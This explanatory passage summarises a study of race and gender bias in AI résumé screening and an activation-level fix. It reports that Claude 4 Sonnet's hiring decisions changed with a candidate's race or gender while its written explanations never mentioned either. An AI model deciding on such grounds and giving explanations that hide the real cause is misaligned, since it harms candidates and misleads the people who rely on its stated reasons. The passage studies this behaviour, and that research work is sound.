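Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or gender.

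They also tried to remove the cause inside four open models. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they averaged each model's internal activations for Black and white people and took the difference as a race direction, u. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

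After they did the same for gender, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Howard University, so it did more than block particular names.

This intervention is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender caused the gaps. It does not show whether the gaps came from a stereotype learned in pretraining or an overcorrection from post-training, because removing information about the candidate's group could stop either one. Since the gaps favored Black and female candidates, an overcorrection is at least as plausible as a stereotype.
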